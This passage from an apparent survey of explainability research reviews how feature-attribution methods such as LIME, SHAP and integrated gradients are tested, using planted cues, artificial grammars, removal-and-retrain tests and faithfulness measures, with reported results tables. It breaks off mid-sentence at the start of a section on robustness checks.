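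They trained five kinds of classifier on reviews of films, phones and books, with five random rules for each combination. They tested explanations only for classifiers that agreed with the rule on at least 90 per cent of the affected reviews, and average agreement was 95 per cent. They then applied each explanation method to reviews whose labels the rule had changed, and counted how many of the two words it placed among its top one to five.

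A greedy procedure like the one in the LIME experiment usually beat LIME and SHAP on the classifiers that nobody can read, but again did poorly on decision trees. Its success surprised Sippy and colleagues because it ignores interactions between words, and their planted rule depends on such an interaction. But the rule needs both words, so removing either one alone shows that word's full effect. The greedy method might well have come last if either word had been enough to satisfy the rule, as in the toy classifier with two "greats".

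The 2a − 1 bound does not apply here because the rest of the review can still predict the label. Reviews that contain "cotton" and "candy" may also contain "fairground", and the classifier could use that instead. In the film reviews, the most closely related pair of words had a correlation of 0.62. Sippy and colleagues average over many random rules so that chance does not favour any one method. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show which words the classifier used. If two words always occur together and the classifier uses one of them at random, a perfectly faithful method will identify the planted one half the time, and so will a method that picks between them at random.

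### Made-up words in real reviews

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, came closer to the "zib" design. They inserted special words that did not occur in the original data, and used three rules:

- One word: one special word means positive and another means negative.
- Word in context: these words determine the label only if a third special word is also in the text.
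- Ordered pair: both words are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For each rule, they copied some original texts, inserted the special words at random positions and labelled the copies according to the rule. They added these copies to the original data, making it 20 per cent larger, so the classifiers had to learn the ordinary task as well as the planted rule. For the two rules that need more than one word, they also put single special words into some original texts without changing the labels.

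They checked the inference with a test set in which every text followed the planted rule. The classifiers were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on it, so they used the cue in at least 99.4 per cent of texts. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, which confirms that the natural words did not help predict the label.

The measure is precision, the share of planted words among the top-scored word (for the first rule) or top two (for the others). On long film reviews the results were:

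| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
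| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The first two rows differ only in how the software reduces a word's gradient to a single score. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient is a list of slopes. Taking the length of that list ignores the slopes' signs, while taking the mean lets positive and negative slopes cancel. Using the mean instead of the length turned the best method for BERT into one of the worst. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used the mean, found planted words only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

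The baseline input matters as much. For BERT and the one-word rule, integrated gradients scored 0.99 when the baseline was BERT's mask token, 0.59 when it was all zeros and 0.28 when it was the padding token. To interpret a pass or fail on such a test, readers need to know which version of integrated gradients the researchers ran.

A score of 0.50 on a two-word rule is ambiguous, because it can mean that the method always finds one of the words and always misses the other. This seems to have happened with the gradient on the LSTMs. On a set of toxic and harmless comments, finding both words of the context rule required going an average of 26 words down the gradient's ranking.

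The method may have left out the third word because the classifiers did not use it. Every text in the test set for the context rule contains that word, so a classifier that ignored it would still be 100 per cent accurate. The word was useful in training, since some original texts contained one of the label words without it, but the accuracy check does not prove that the classifiers learned to use it. Removing the third word from the test texts and checking whether the answers changed would have shown whether they did.

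### Altered photographs

Zhou and colleagues used the same idea on images. They trained 100 networks, each to distinguish two similar species of bird, but assigned the labels at random. They altered the photographs with positive labels in one of five ways, such as adding a watermark, dimming the centre or blurring the edges. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, which they could do only by detecting the alteration.

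For these networks, they added up the sizes of all the pixel scores and measured what share fell inside the region that the alteration could affect. They expected nearly 100 per cent. SHAP did best of the five methods, averaging 69 per cent. But the region covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so random scores would have averaged 40 per cent.

This is a much harder test than a pointing game because faint scores over a large area add up. If the region covers a tenth of the image and its pixels score nine times as high as the others, it still gets only half of the total, even though a person would easily see that it stood out. The results during training are more damaging because they don't depend on reaching a particular share. As a network became more accurate, it must have relied more on the alteration, so the share should have risen, but it rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks.

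In another experiment, they kept some of the link between the photographs and the labels. They used Shapley values to calculate that, if the classifier is perfect, the altered region should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70 per cent if r is 0.8. SHAP's scores followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This mismatch is not necessarily evidence against SHAP, because the calculation divides up the network's accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides up the network's output for one image.

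### Networks trained on grammars

Sometimes the cue is a relation between parts of the input. Hao wrote networks by hand for such tasks. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema instead trained small LSTMs on strings from artificial grammars until the networks made no mistakes. In the simplest grammar, a string is correct if its first two symbols are the same, so "aabcb" is correct and "cabcb" is not. Neither of these symbols is informative alone, so the explanation methods in this experiment score pairs of symbols.

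The second grammar requires round and square brackets to nest properly, as in "[()]", and the reference is the matching pairs of brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema made the incorrect strings by replacing one bracket in a correct string with another.

They scored each method by how highly it ranked the right partner for each symbol, where 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0.5. Group ablation removes two symbols together and records the change in the output. The Shapley interaction index extends Shapley values to pairs, integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients twice, and Archipelago keeps a group of symbols and replaces everything else. All four need something to put in place of a missing symbol:

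| Method | Same symbols, zeros | Same symbols, correct strings | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.555 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.591 | 0.837 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.466 | 0.528 |

No method was reliable when the replacements were zeros. Three methods were perfect on the first grammar when the replacements were symbols drawn from correct strings. Archipelago was perfect only when the replacements came from incorrect strings. For brackets, the best replacement was the other type of bracket, such as "[" for "(".

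Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by using the rules of the grammar, but a network could classify every bracket string correctly by counting. Changing a single bracket always leaves unequal numbers of "(" and ")" or of "[" and "]", so the network wouldn't need to work out which brackets belong together. The perfect score of group ablation suggests that this LSTM did more than count, because a counting network would respond in the same way if any "(" and any ")" became square brackets, whether or not they matched. But this evidence comes from the network's behaviour on altered strings, not from its accuracy. For accuracy alone to show that a network uses the rules, the incorrect strings would have to include some with the right number of each bracket in the wrong order.

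The results on artificial grammars did not hold for ordinary English. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the methods to RoBERTa, a transformer trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically. A baseline of zeros, which had done badly on brackets, gave some of the best results, with 0.746 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.702 for group ablation. Either success on artificial grammars does not predict success on English, or RoBERTa relies less on these grammatical links than a linguist would expect. We can't tell which from this experiment, because nobody knows what RoBERTa relied on.

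### When natural cues still work

Most real shortcuts sit beside good evidence, and a model can use both. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created this situation with the names of actors in film reviews. They put one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Only about 0.3 per cent of the training reviews contained a planted name. They then tested the same reviews with different names:

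| Review | Original actor | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Swapping one planted name for the other must have changed GPT-2's answer for at least 42 per cent of positive reviews and 54 per cent of negative ones. In many of the rest, the other words probably determined the answer. A pointing game that required explanations to rank the name first in every review would therefore penalise faithful ones. GPT-2 was 96.8 per cent accurate on positive reviews with the "good" actor, but high accuracy is weak evidence that a model used the cue when it could have done nearly as well without it.

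How much the model relies on a planted cue also depends on how often the cue appears in the training data. When 1 per cent of the training reviews contained a planted name, GPT-2 misclassified every review that named the wrong actor. A name that appeared in only 0.1 per cent of the training data and was only 80 per cent reliable still reduced accuracy by 4 per cent on reviews of the opposite kind.

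Eshuijs and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside the network. They ran the model on reviews with a neutral name, but copied in the activity that the "bad" actor's name had caused in the first MLP and a few late attention heads. This alone reproduced 57 per cent of that name's effect on positive reviews, which is good evidence that the name affects the answer through those components. The evidence does not depend on any attribution method.

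### When a missing cue is informative

In the altered photographs, the network could recognise a negative image by its lack of a watermark. Zhou and colleagues found that the methods often located the watermark's position better when the watermark was present than when it was missing. They suggest that the networks check for a watermark and classify the image as negative if they detect none. A method that hides parts of the image can easily cover a watermark but cannot add one.

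A similar problem arises in deciding which locations the reference should include. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could classify an image as negative because the top has no watermark, and an explanation that highlights the top would be correct. Some earlier benchmarks accepted only the mark's actual location. Zhou and colleagues accept every location where a mark could have been, which avoids rejecting correct explanations but makes the test less precise.

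*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an image classifier that was trained on data that included a planted patch and that misclassified a test image without the patch. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image, could not show the patch because it was not in the test image. Tracing the error to the most influential training images did reveal it.

A model may also have a default answer. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, using language models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Each prompt listed examples, nearly all of which fitted two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. One decisive example, such as turning "vvv" into "vvvvv", showed that the rule was to add two. An explanation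 passed the stricter version of the test if it gave that example the highest score.

Each rule was correct for half of the questions, and after some training on the tasks the models answered correctly. By the 2a − 1 argument, the decisive example must have mattered, in that its opposite would have changed the answer. Yet in one task, where the rule was to pick a letter either by its position or because it was the odd one out, occlusion ranked the decisive example first in only 56 per cent of cases. Without that example, the smallest Gemma model defaulted to position, and was right 98 per cent of the time when position was the correct rule and 0.5 per cent when it was not.

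Occlusion therefore correctly showed that removing the example often made no difference, and the reference correctly identified the example as what determined the answer. The two methods compare the prompt with different alternatives, and the right score depends on which alternative is used, as it did for "link".

As with BERT, the length of the gradient usually beat integrated gradients, which did worst of the gradient-based methods on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the path integrated gradients takes from zeros to the full prompt passes through inputs that no longer pose the same problem. Gradient-based methods also tended to do worse on larger models, so a good result on a small model may not hold for a larger one in the same family.

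### When several cues are enough

A model need not use a planted cue if the old cues still work. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, and which treated only the background as the correct explanation. A network trained on these images was highly accurate when shown only the background, only the animal, or both, so an explanation that highlighted the dog could have been right. Cutting out the animal also leaves an animal-shaped hole, so the remaining image is not purely background.

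The planted cues can also duplicate one another. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Any one of these articles reveals the label, so an explanation that identifies only one may be complete. Zhou and colleagues therefore require an explanation to identify at least one article, and consider it desirable to identify them all.

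They used these reviews to test attention weights, which set how much each position contributes to a network's summary of the text and which some researchers read as explanations. The networks were more than 97 per cent accurate, but across 11 training runs the articles received on average only 10.3 per cent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. The duplicates can't explain this, because the figure is the total for all the articles. A better explanation is that the network had already mixed information from neighbouring words before it applied the attention weights, so the weight on "beer" may also have covered information from the "the" before it. In that case the weights may correctly show how much each position inside the network contributes, but still mislead anyone who reads them as scores for words.

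### Changing the test sentences

If planted and grammatical cues stand in for the cues people care about, it matters whether the choice of stand-in affects the result. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) tested this on three language models with about seven billion parameters each. Serrano compared gradient times input with the length of the gradient on three sets of sentences.

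The first set came from BLiMP, the collection that Yin and Neubig used. Its sentences are grammatical but often strange, such as one about a niece of most senators who has not descended most slopes. For the second set, Serrano had the models write ordinary sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, and marked the cues by hand. The models predicted these sentences much better. Mistral's perplexity, roughly the number of words it was choosing between at each step, was 43, compared with 946 on the first set. For the third set, the models wrote sentences about books and their main characters, in which the book's title was the cue for the character's name.

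The table gives the average share of the preceding text that one must go through, from the highest score down, before reaching a cue. A lower share is better.

| Model and sentences | Gradient × input | Gradient length | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, BLiMP | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2, ordinary sentences | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2, books | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
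| Mistral, ordinary sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, books | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Gradient length was still the better method when ordinary sentences replaced the strange ones, though its lead almost vanished for Llama 2. When sentences from books replaced the grammar sentences, gradient length became the worse method, and neither method beat a random order. On OLMo, the third model, neither method was clearly better than chance on any of the sets. The book sentences were longer, but the recommended method still differed from the one for the grammar sentences when Serrano looked only at the shorter half.

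Serrano concludes that the cues in a test should resemble those that people will want to find in practice. This is sensible, but the experiment changed more than the type of cue. For grammar, the methods explained why the model chose one verb form over the other, but for books they explained why it chose the name at all, with no alternative for contrast. A model may predict "Pip" partly because the sentence calls for a name, in which case an explanation would be right to highlight a word like "protagonist". Some sentences also mention the author, and "by Patrick Rothfuss" could help a model to produce "Kvothe" without the title. The poor results on books may therefore be partly due to the missing contrast and an incomplete reference.

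### Planted cues and real ones

Planted cues are probably easier to find than real ones. A word like "zib" has no other meaning, determines the label perfectly and occurs nowhere else. Bastings and colleagues give a more typical example from real film reviews, where classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means nothing without the other words, and their order matters. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every planted word in the film reviews but only 35 per cent of the words in the context rule, so finding the simplest cue is weak evidence that a method would find ratings. Bastings and colleagues also doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

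A cue's visibility may also affect how much credit an explanation gives it. When Zhou and colleagues made watermarks larger, SHAP gave them more of the credit, although the networks relied on the watermark at every size. This matters because developers most need help finding cues that are hard to see.

For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend that before examining a real model, developers plant the kind of cue they are worried about, train a model that must use it, and check whether their explanation method finds it. If the method misses the cue, they have a strong reason to choose another, but finding it is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because the developers knew what to look for and the real model had different training data.

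Newer work also searches for cues that nobody planted. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that should be irrelevant to the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Another language model then edits texts so that researchers can check whether a pattern affects the classifier's answer. This gives evidence about real shortcuts, but only those the first model proposes. Researchers can count how often a method misses a planted cue, but they don't know how many natural shortcuts such a search has missed.

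## No reference: removing what the explanation marks

Most film reviews contain no planted word, and nobody can directly see what an ordinary classifier relied on. But anyone who can run the classifier can test an explanation by deleting the words it marks and running the classifier again. If those words mattered, the output should change. A second test keeps only the marked words, and the output should stay the same if no other words mattered.

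### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two halves of this idea into scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label when it reads the whole text x, and let r be the marked words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.40 without the marked words and to 0.85 with only the marked words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good results, because a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a large value means the marked words are not sufficient.

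An explanation could get high comprehensiveness just by marking the whole text, so researchers have to limit the number of marked words. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results. They also test random scores for comparison:

| Method | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | Sentence pairs, comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs, sufficiency |
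|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME does best in every column, but the values mean little without the last row. The sentence pairs have about 16 words each, so the top 5 per cent is at most one word, and even a perfect explanation would often look insufficient. On film reviews, attention weights agreed best with human-marked words but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods.

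### When either word is enough

The toy classifier adds up both occurrences of "great" in a review, but either one alone is enough for it to output 1. Marking only the first "great" therefore gives a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as marking only "movie". It also gives a sufficiency of 0, which is the perfect score.

If the classifier instead needs both words, the problem reverses. Removing one lowers the output to 0, so marking just one already gives the highest possible comprehensiveness, and only sufficiency reveals that something is missing:

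| Marked words | Either is enough: comprehensiveness | Either is enough: sufficiency | Both needed: comprehensiveness | Both needed: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "great" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers therefore need both measures to detect incomplete explanations. Comprehensiveness can also underrate a ranking. If either "great" is enough for the prediction and a method ranks the words "great", "movie", "great", comprehensiveness stays at 0 until the third deletion. Only sufficiency reflects that the method put one of the right words first.

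### Checking the size of the scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which words the explanation marks. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also checks the numbers:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here φ is the list of scores, I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over the changes the researcher chose to try. If each word is 1 when present and 0 when absent, I · φ is the sum of the removed words' scores, which is the fall in output that the explanation predicts. The rest of the expression is the actual fall. An infidelity of 0 means every prediction was right.

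For the toy classifier, the result depends on which words the researcher removes:

| Scores for the two "greats" | One removed at a time | Both removed together | All three removals, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| ½ and ½ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| ⅓ and ⅓ | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

Each row is the best in one column. The scores in the first row come from occlusion, and those in the second are Shapley values. No standard method is designed to give each word ⅓, but those scores have the lowest infidelity when the three removals are equally common.

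### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to all these measures is that a text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may fall because the input is damaged rather than because evidence was removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They took an image classifier with 76.68 per cent accuracy and replaced 90 per cent of each image's pixels, chosen at random, with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new classifiers on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original classifier could not use it.

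Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They point out that for a single trained model, the cause of the fall is not in doubt, because replacing part of the input changed that model's output. A different model, trained on such inputs, might have responded differently.

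They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a judgement, someone replaces the word with a mask token, a special symbol for a missing word, which the model never saw during sentiment training. Suppose the model gives "superb" a positive probability of 0.95. If it happens to give the mask token 0.50, the importance of "superb" is the difference, 0.45. If a model from another training run gives the mask token 0.90, the importance is only 0.05, although both models learned the same thing about "superb".

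The choice of replacement matters too. Sarpong and Commey list blurred images and paraphrased sentences among the references researchers use besides zeros and averages. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words from texts, using ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa per dataset. The models stayed most accurate when a mask token replaced the words or when the words were excluded from attention. On film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with mask tokens did.

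Averaging over plausible words chosen by a language model produces the most natural texts. It was still regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words add opinions to the text.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image with an explanation method, replace the top-ranked share with the average colour, and train a new network on the altered images. The lower its accuracy, the better the explanation method. Since the new network was trained on such images, their unfamiliarity should not lower its accuracy.

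The test covered three collections of photographs, with five networks trained for each setting. Three gradient-based methods (the gradient itself, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than a random ranking, whatever share of the pixels was removed. All three had seemed to work when the networks were not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the results for 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than a random ranking.

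But ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the images, not what the original network relied on. Suppose every positive review contains both "great" and "superb", and a classifier uses only "great". A faithful explanation marks "great". After that word is removed, the new classifier learns to use "superb" and is just as accurate, so the explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for redundant features.

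The same gap affects the artificial example that they use to justify retraining. It has 16 features, of which four contain a signal about the label, and all 16 share a source of noise. The worst possible ranking, in their view, puts the other twelve first. Without retraining, removing those twelve quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy, which they treat as a false result. But by their formula the twelve are suppressor variables. The original model probably relied on them to cancel the noise, in which case the fall in accuracy correctly reflected their importance to that model. The retrained model kept its accuracy because it could cancel the noise using only the four remaining features.

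### Removing words step by step

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to deal with redundancy. Its example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation marks only "great", masking that word leaves "liked", which still shows that the review is positive. Recursive ROAR masks the top tenth of the words, trains a new model, computes new explanations from that model, and masks the next tenth. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should mark "liked".

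They summarise the results in a single percentage. It is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the method, divided by the area there would be if the first deletion removed all useful information. A method no better than random gets 0, and a negative score means it is worse. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
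|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Questions about stories (bAbI-3) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method is best in every case. Integrated gradients is the better of the two gradient methods for RoBERTa on sentence pairs, but worse than random for the LSTM on the same data. However, these results were obtained with a baseline of all zeros, which Bastings and colleagues found made integrated gradients much worse at finding planted words in BERT. The baseline may therefore explain some of the bad scores.

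Removal can also add information. If an explanation marks "bad" in negative reviews, masking it there leaves "bad" only in positive reviews. The retrained model can learn this, and its accuracy may rise. Madsen and colleagues saw a small rise on the story questions after masking 60 per cent of the words. They argue that such leaks can only make a method look less faithful than it is. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises a similar concern about images, where the positions of the missing pixels are an extra cue for the retrained network.

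Retraining, however refined, measures only how well an explanation method works on average for classifiers of a given design on a given dataset. A developer can't use it to find out how well the method works for one particular classifier.

### Solid blocks and scattered dots

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of what a method removes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half the pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used the network. Retrained networks were still 71 per cent accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 per cent accurate when they formed a single rectangle in a random position. Scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, whereas a rectangle can hide a whole part of the bird, such as its head, which is harder to guess.

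They then smoothed the maps of pixel scores from several explanation methods. Smoothing makes the removed areas more compact, but it uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet one form of smoothing improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. Smoothing improved results slightly more often under ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to reduce such distortions.

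This does not prove that smoothed maps are less faithful. Averaging out noise adds no information to a measurement, but it can still make it more accurate. Comparing random pixels with random rectangles gives stronger evidence against ROAR, because neither could be faithful, yet one scored far better. The comparison also casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others spread their deletions over the image.

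### Training models to expect gaps

Researchers don't have to retrain a model for every test if it has already learned to handle missing words. During training, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each text that has the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. On complete texts, the resulting models were 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary models, averaged over six datasets. On texts with random words missing, they were up to 22.9 points more accurate.

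The explanations' scores changed much more. In the table, random search tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. Local search starts from several random sets and keeps swapping words as long as the score improves.

| Method | BoolQ, comprehensiveness, ordinary model | BoolQ, comprehensiveness, trained with gaps | SNLI, sufficiency, ordinary model | SNLI, sufficiency, trained with gaps |
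|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Random search | 0.56 | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Local search | 0.73 | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0.14 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, comprehensiveness fell for every method. Hase and colleagues conclude that it is easier to find deletions that push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme, because the resulting texts are unfamiliar to it. That probably explains most of the drop, but a model trained on fragments may also have learned to answer from whatever evidence is left. Removing a few words would then lower its confidence less because it actually depends less on each of them.

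Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this training to any number of missing words. RoBERTa and similar models learn to fill in masked words during their original training, but usually with only 12 or 15 per cent of the words masked, whereas removal tests mask up to 100 per cent. During fine-tuning, Madsen and colleagues left half of the texts in each batch complete and masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half.

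Random masking still differs from masking guided by an explanation, because it will seldom remove exactly the words that express an opinion. Madsen and colleagues therefore use a statistical test to check whether the model's internal activity differs between texts masked according to an explanation and texts masked at random. They acknowledge that passing this test does not prove that the inputs are familiar to the model. But earlier removal tests lacked such a check, and this one applies to the model that people will actually use.

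The developer must be able to fine-tune the model. Someone who wants to explain an existing model without changing it cannot use this solution.

### Faithful to which intervention?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this kind of training part of the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a chosen set of interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask, and a tolerance ξ. A faithful attribution must satisfy two conditions:

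- Agreement: the change in output that the scores predict differs from the observed change by at most ξ.
- Validity: the interventions are of a kind that the model's training prepared it for.

By this definition, an ordinary removal test is invalid whatever its scores. Steerling-8B, the language model built to meet the conditions, learns by restoring masked tokens, with anything from none to all of the text masked. Its whole interpretable design seems to reduce performance moderately. On benchmarks, it came within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

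For the toy classifier, occlusion's scores of zero match the effect of masking one "great" but are off by 1 for masking both. The same explanation is therefore faithful for one set of interventions and unfaithful for the other. An experiment can determine whether an explanation is faithful for a given set of interventions, though this is far from Jacovi and Goldberg's question of whether it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

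Even when a masked input is valid because the model has learned to handle masks, the model's response may not show the effect of the word's absence. A model that has learned to restore missing words may guess a masked "great" from the rest of the sentence and continue almost as if the word were there.

Researchers also apply removal inside models, where ordinary training does not prepare the model for it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) broke down the activity in one layer of GPT-2 into features, changed the activity of single features, and measured how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of this shift and the importance that SHAP assigned was only 0.26 to 0.28. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed much better with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80 in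 one of the two set-ups.

The low correlation is weak evidence against SHAP, because the attribution methods explained small classifiers trained on the features, while the interventions changed the output of GPT-2 itself. If GPT-2 relies on different features than the classifiers do, the correlation could be low even though SHAP described the classifiers correctly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in known ways. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, attribution methods ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one in about 79 per cent of comparisons. When they deleted a word expressing an opinion, the figure was 52 per cent, close to chance. The deleted word's features are probably inactive in the new sentence, so the methods can attribute little to them.

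### Scoring removal by removal

If researchers compare methods by removing the top-scored word and measuring how far the output falls, no method can beat occlusion, which ranks words by that same fall. This result follows from how occlusion is defined, so it isn't evidence that occlusion is more faithful in any wider sense.

Yeh and colleagues proved that this happens quite generally. The explanation with the lowest possible infidelity is occlusion if the changes remove one feature at a time, the gradient if they are tiny changes to one feature, and Shapley values if they remove random groups of features with certain probabilities. Madsen and colleagues report that methods based on masking were usually more faithful than gradient-based ones in their masked models, but some of that advantage must come from using masking for both the explanation and the test.

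Searching for the best-scoring words makes the test fully circular, because the same score both selects the explanation and evaluates it. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, random search had better sufficiency than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, although it used no information about how the model works beyond the score itself. They see nothing wrong with this if the model has been trained on texts with gaps. If someone wants to know which few words preserve the prediction, a search is the most direct method.

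Using the score as a proxy for what the model relied on causes problems, because a search will also find cases where the two differ. On a set of medical trial reports, local search found words that left an ordinary model about 21 percentage points more confident, on average, than the full report did. That is a sufficiency of −0.21, which counts as better than perfect. But such an explanation leaves out whatever lowered the model's confidence on the full report, so it cannot account for the model's actual confidence.

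A worse case can arise when one network learns to choose the words and another learns to predict from them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first network often learns to encode the prediction in its choice. For example, it might keep a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. The second network would learn this code, and the punctuation marks would pass the sufficiency test.

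Researchers can reduce the circularity by testing an explanation with a different intervention from the one that produced it. If a method selects words by masking them, researchers can instead replace those words with others that fit the sentence, such as "links" for "link" in the agreement tests. If the explanation also predicts the effect of these replacements, its success does not depend on how the model reacts to masks.

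A removal test shows how a specific intervention affects a specific model. For the nap review, deleting SHAP's top words lowered the probability of the positive label far more than deleting LIME's did. Circularity explains little of this gap, since both methods work by altering the input. The result is good evidence that the classifier's prediction for this sentence changes when those words are removed. It does not support Attanasio and colleagues' broader conclusion that "great" has the same effect in any context. Testing that would require putting "great" into other sentences.

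## No reference: consistency across inputs, models and methods

A removal test checks an explanation by damaging the input. Researchers can also leave the input intact, or nearly intact, and check whether explanations from different inputs, models or methods are consistent. All of these checks depend on an assumption about which explanations should match.

### Similar inputs, similar explanations

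The prediction assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe implies that an explanation should hardly change when the input and output hardly change. Ding and Koehn check this for language models. To measure it for an input x, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, search nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

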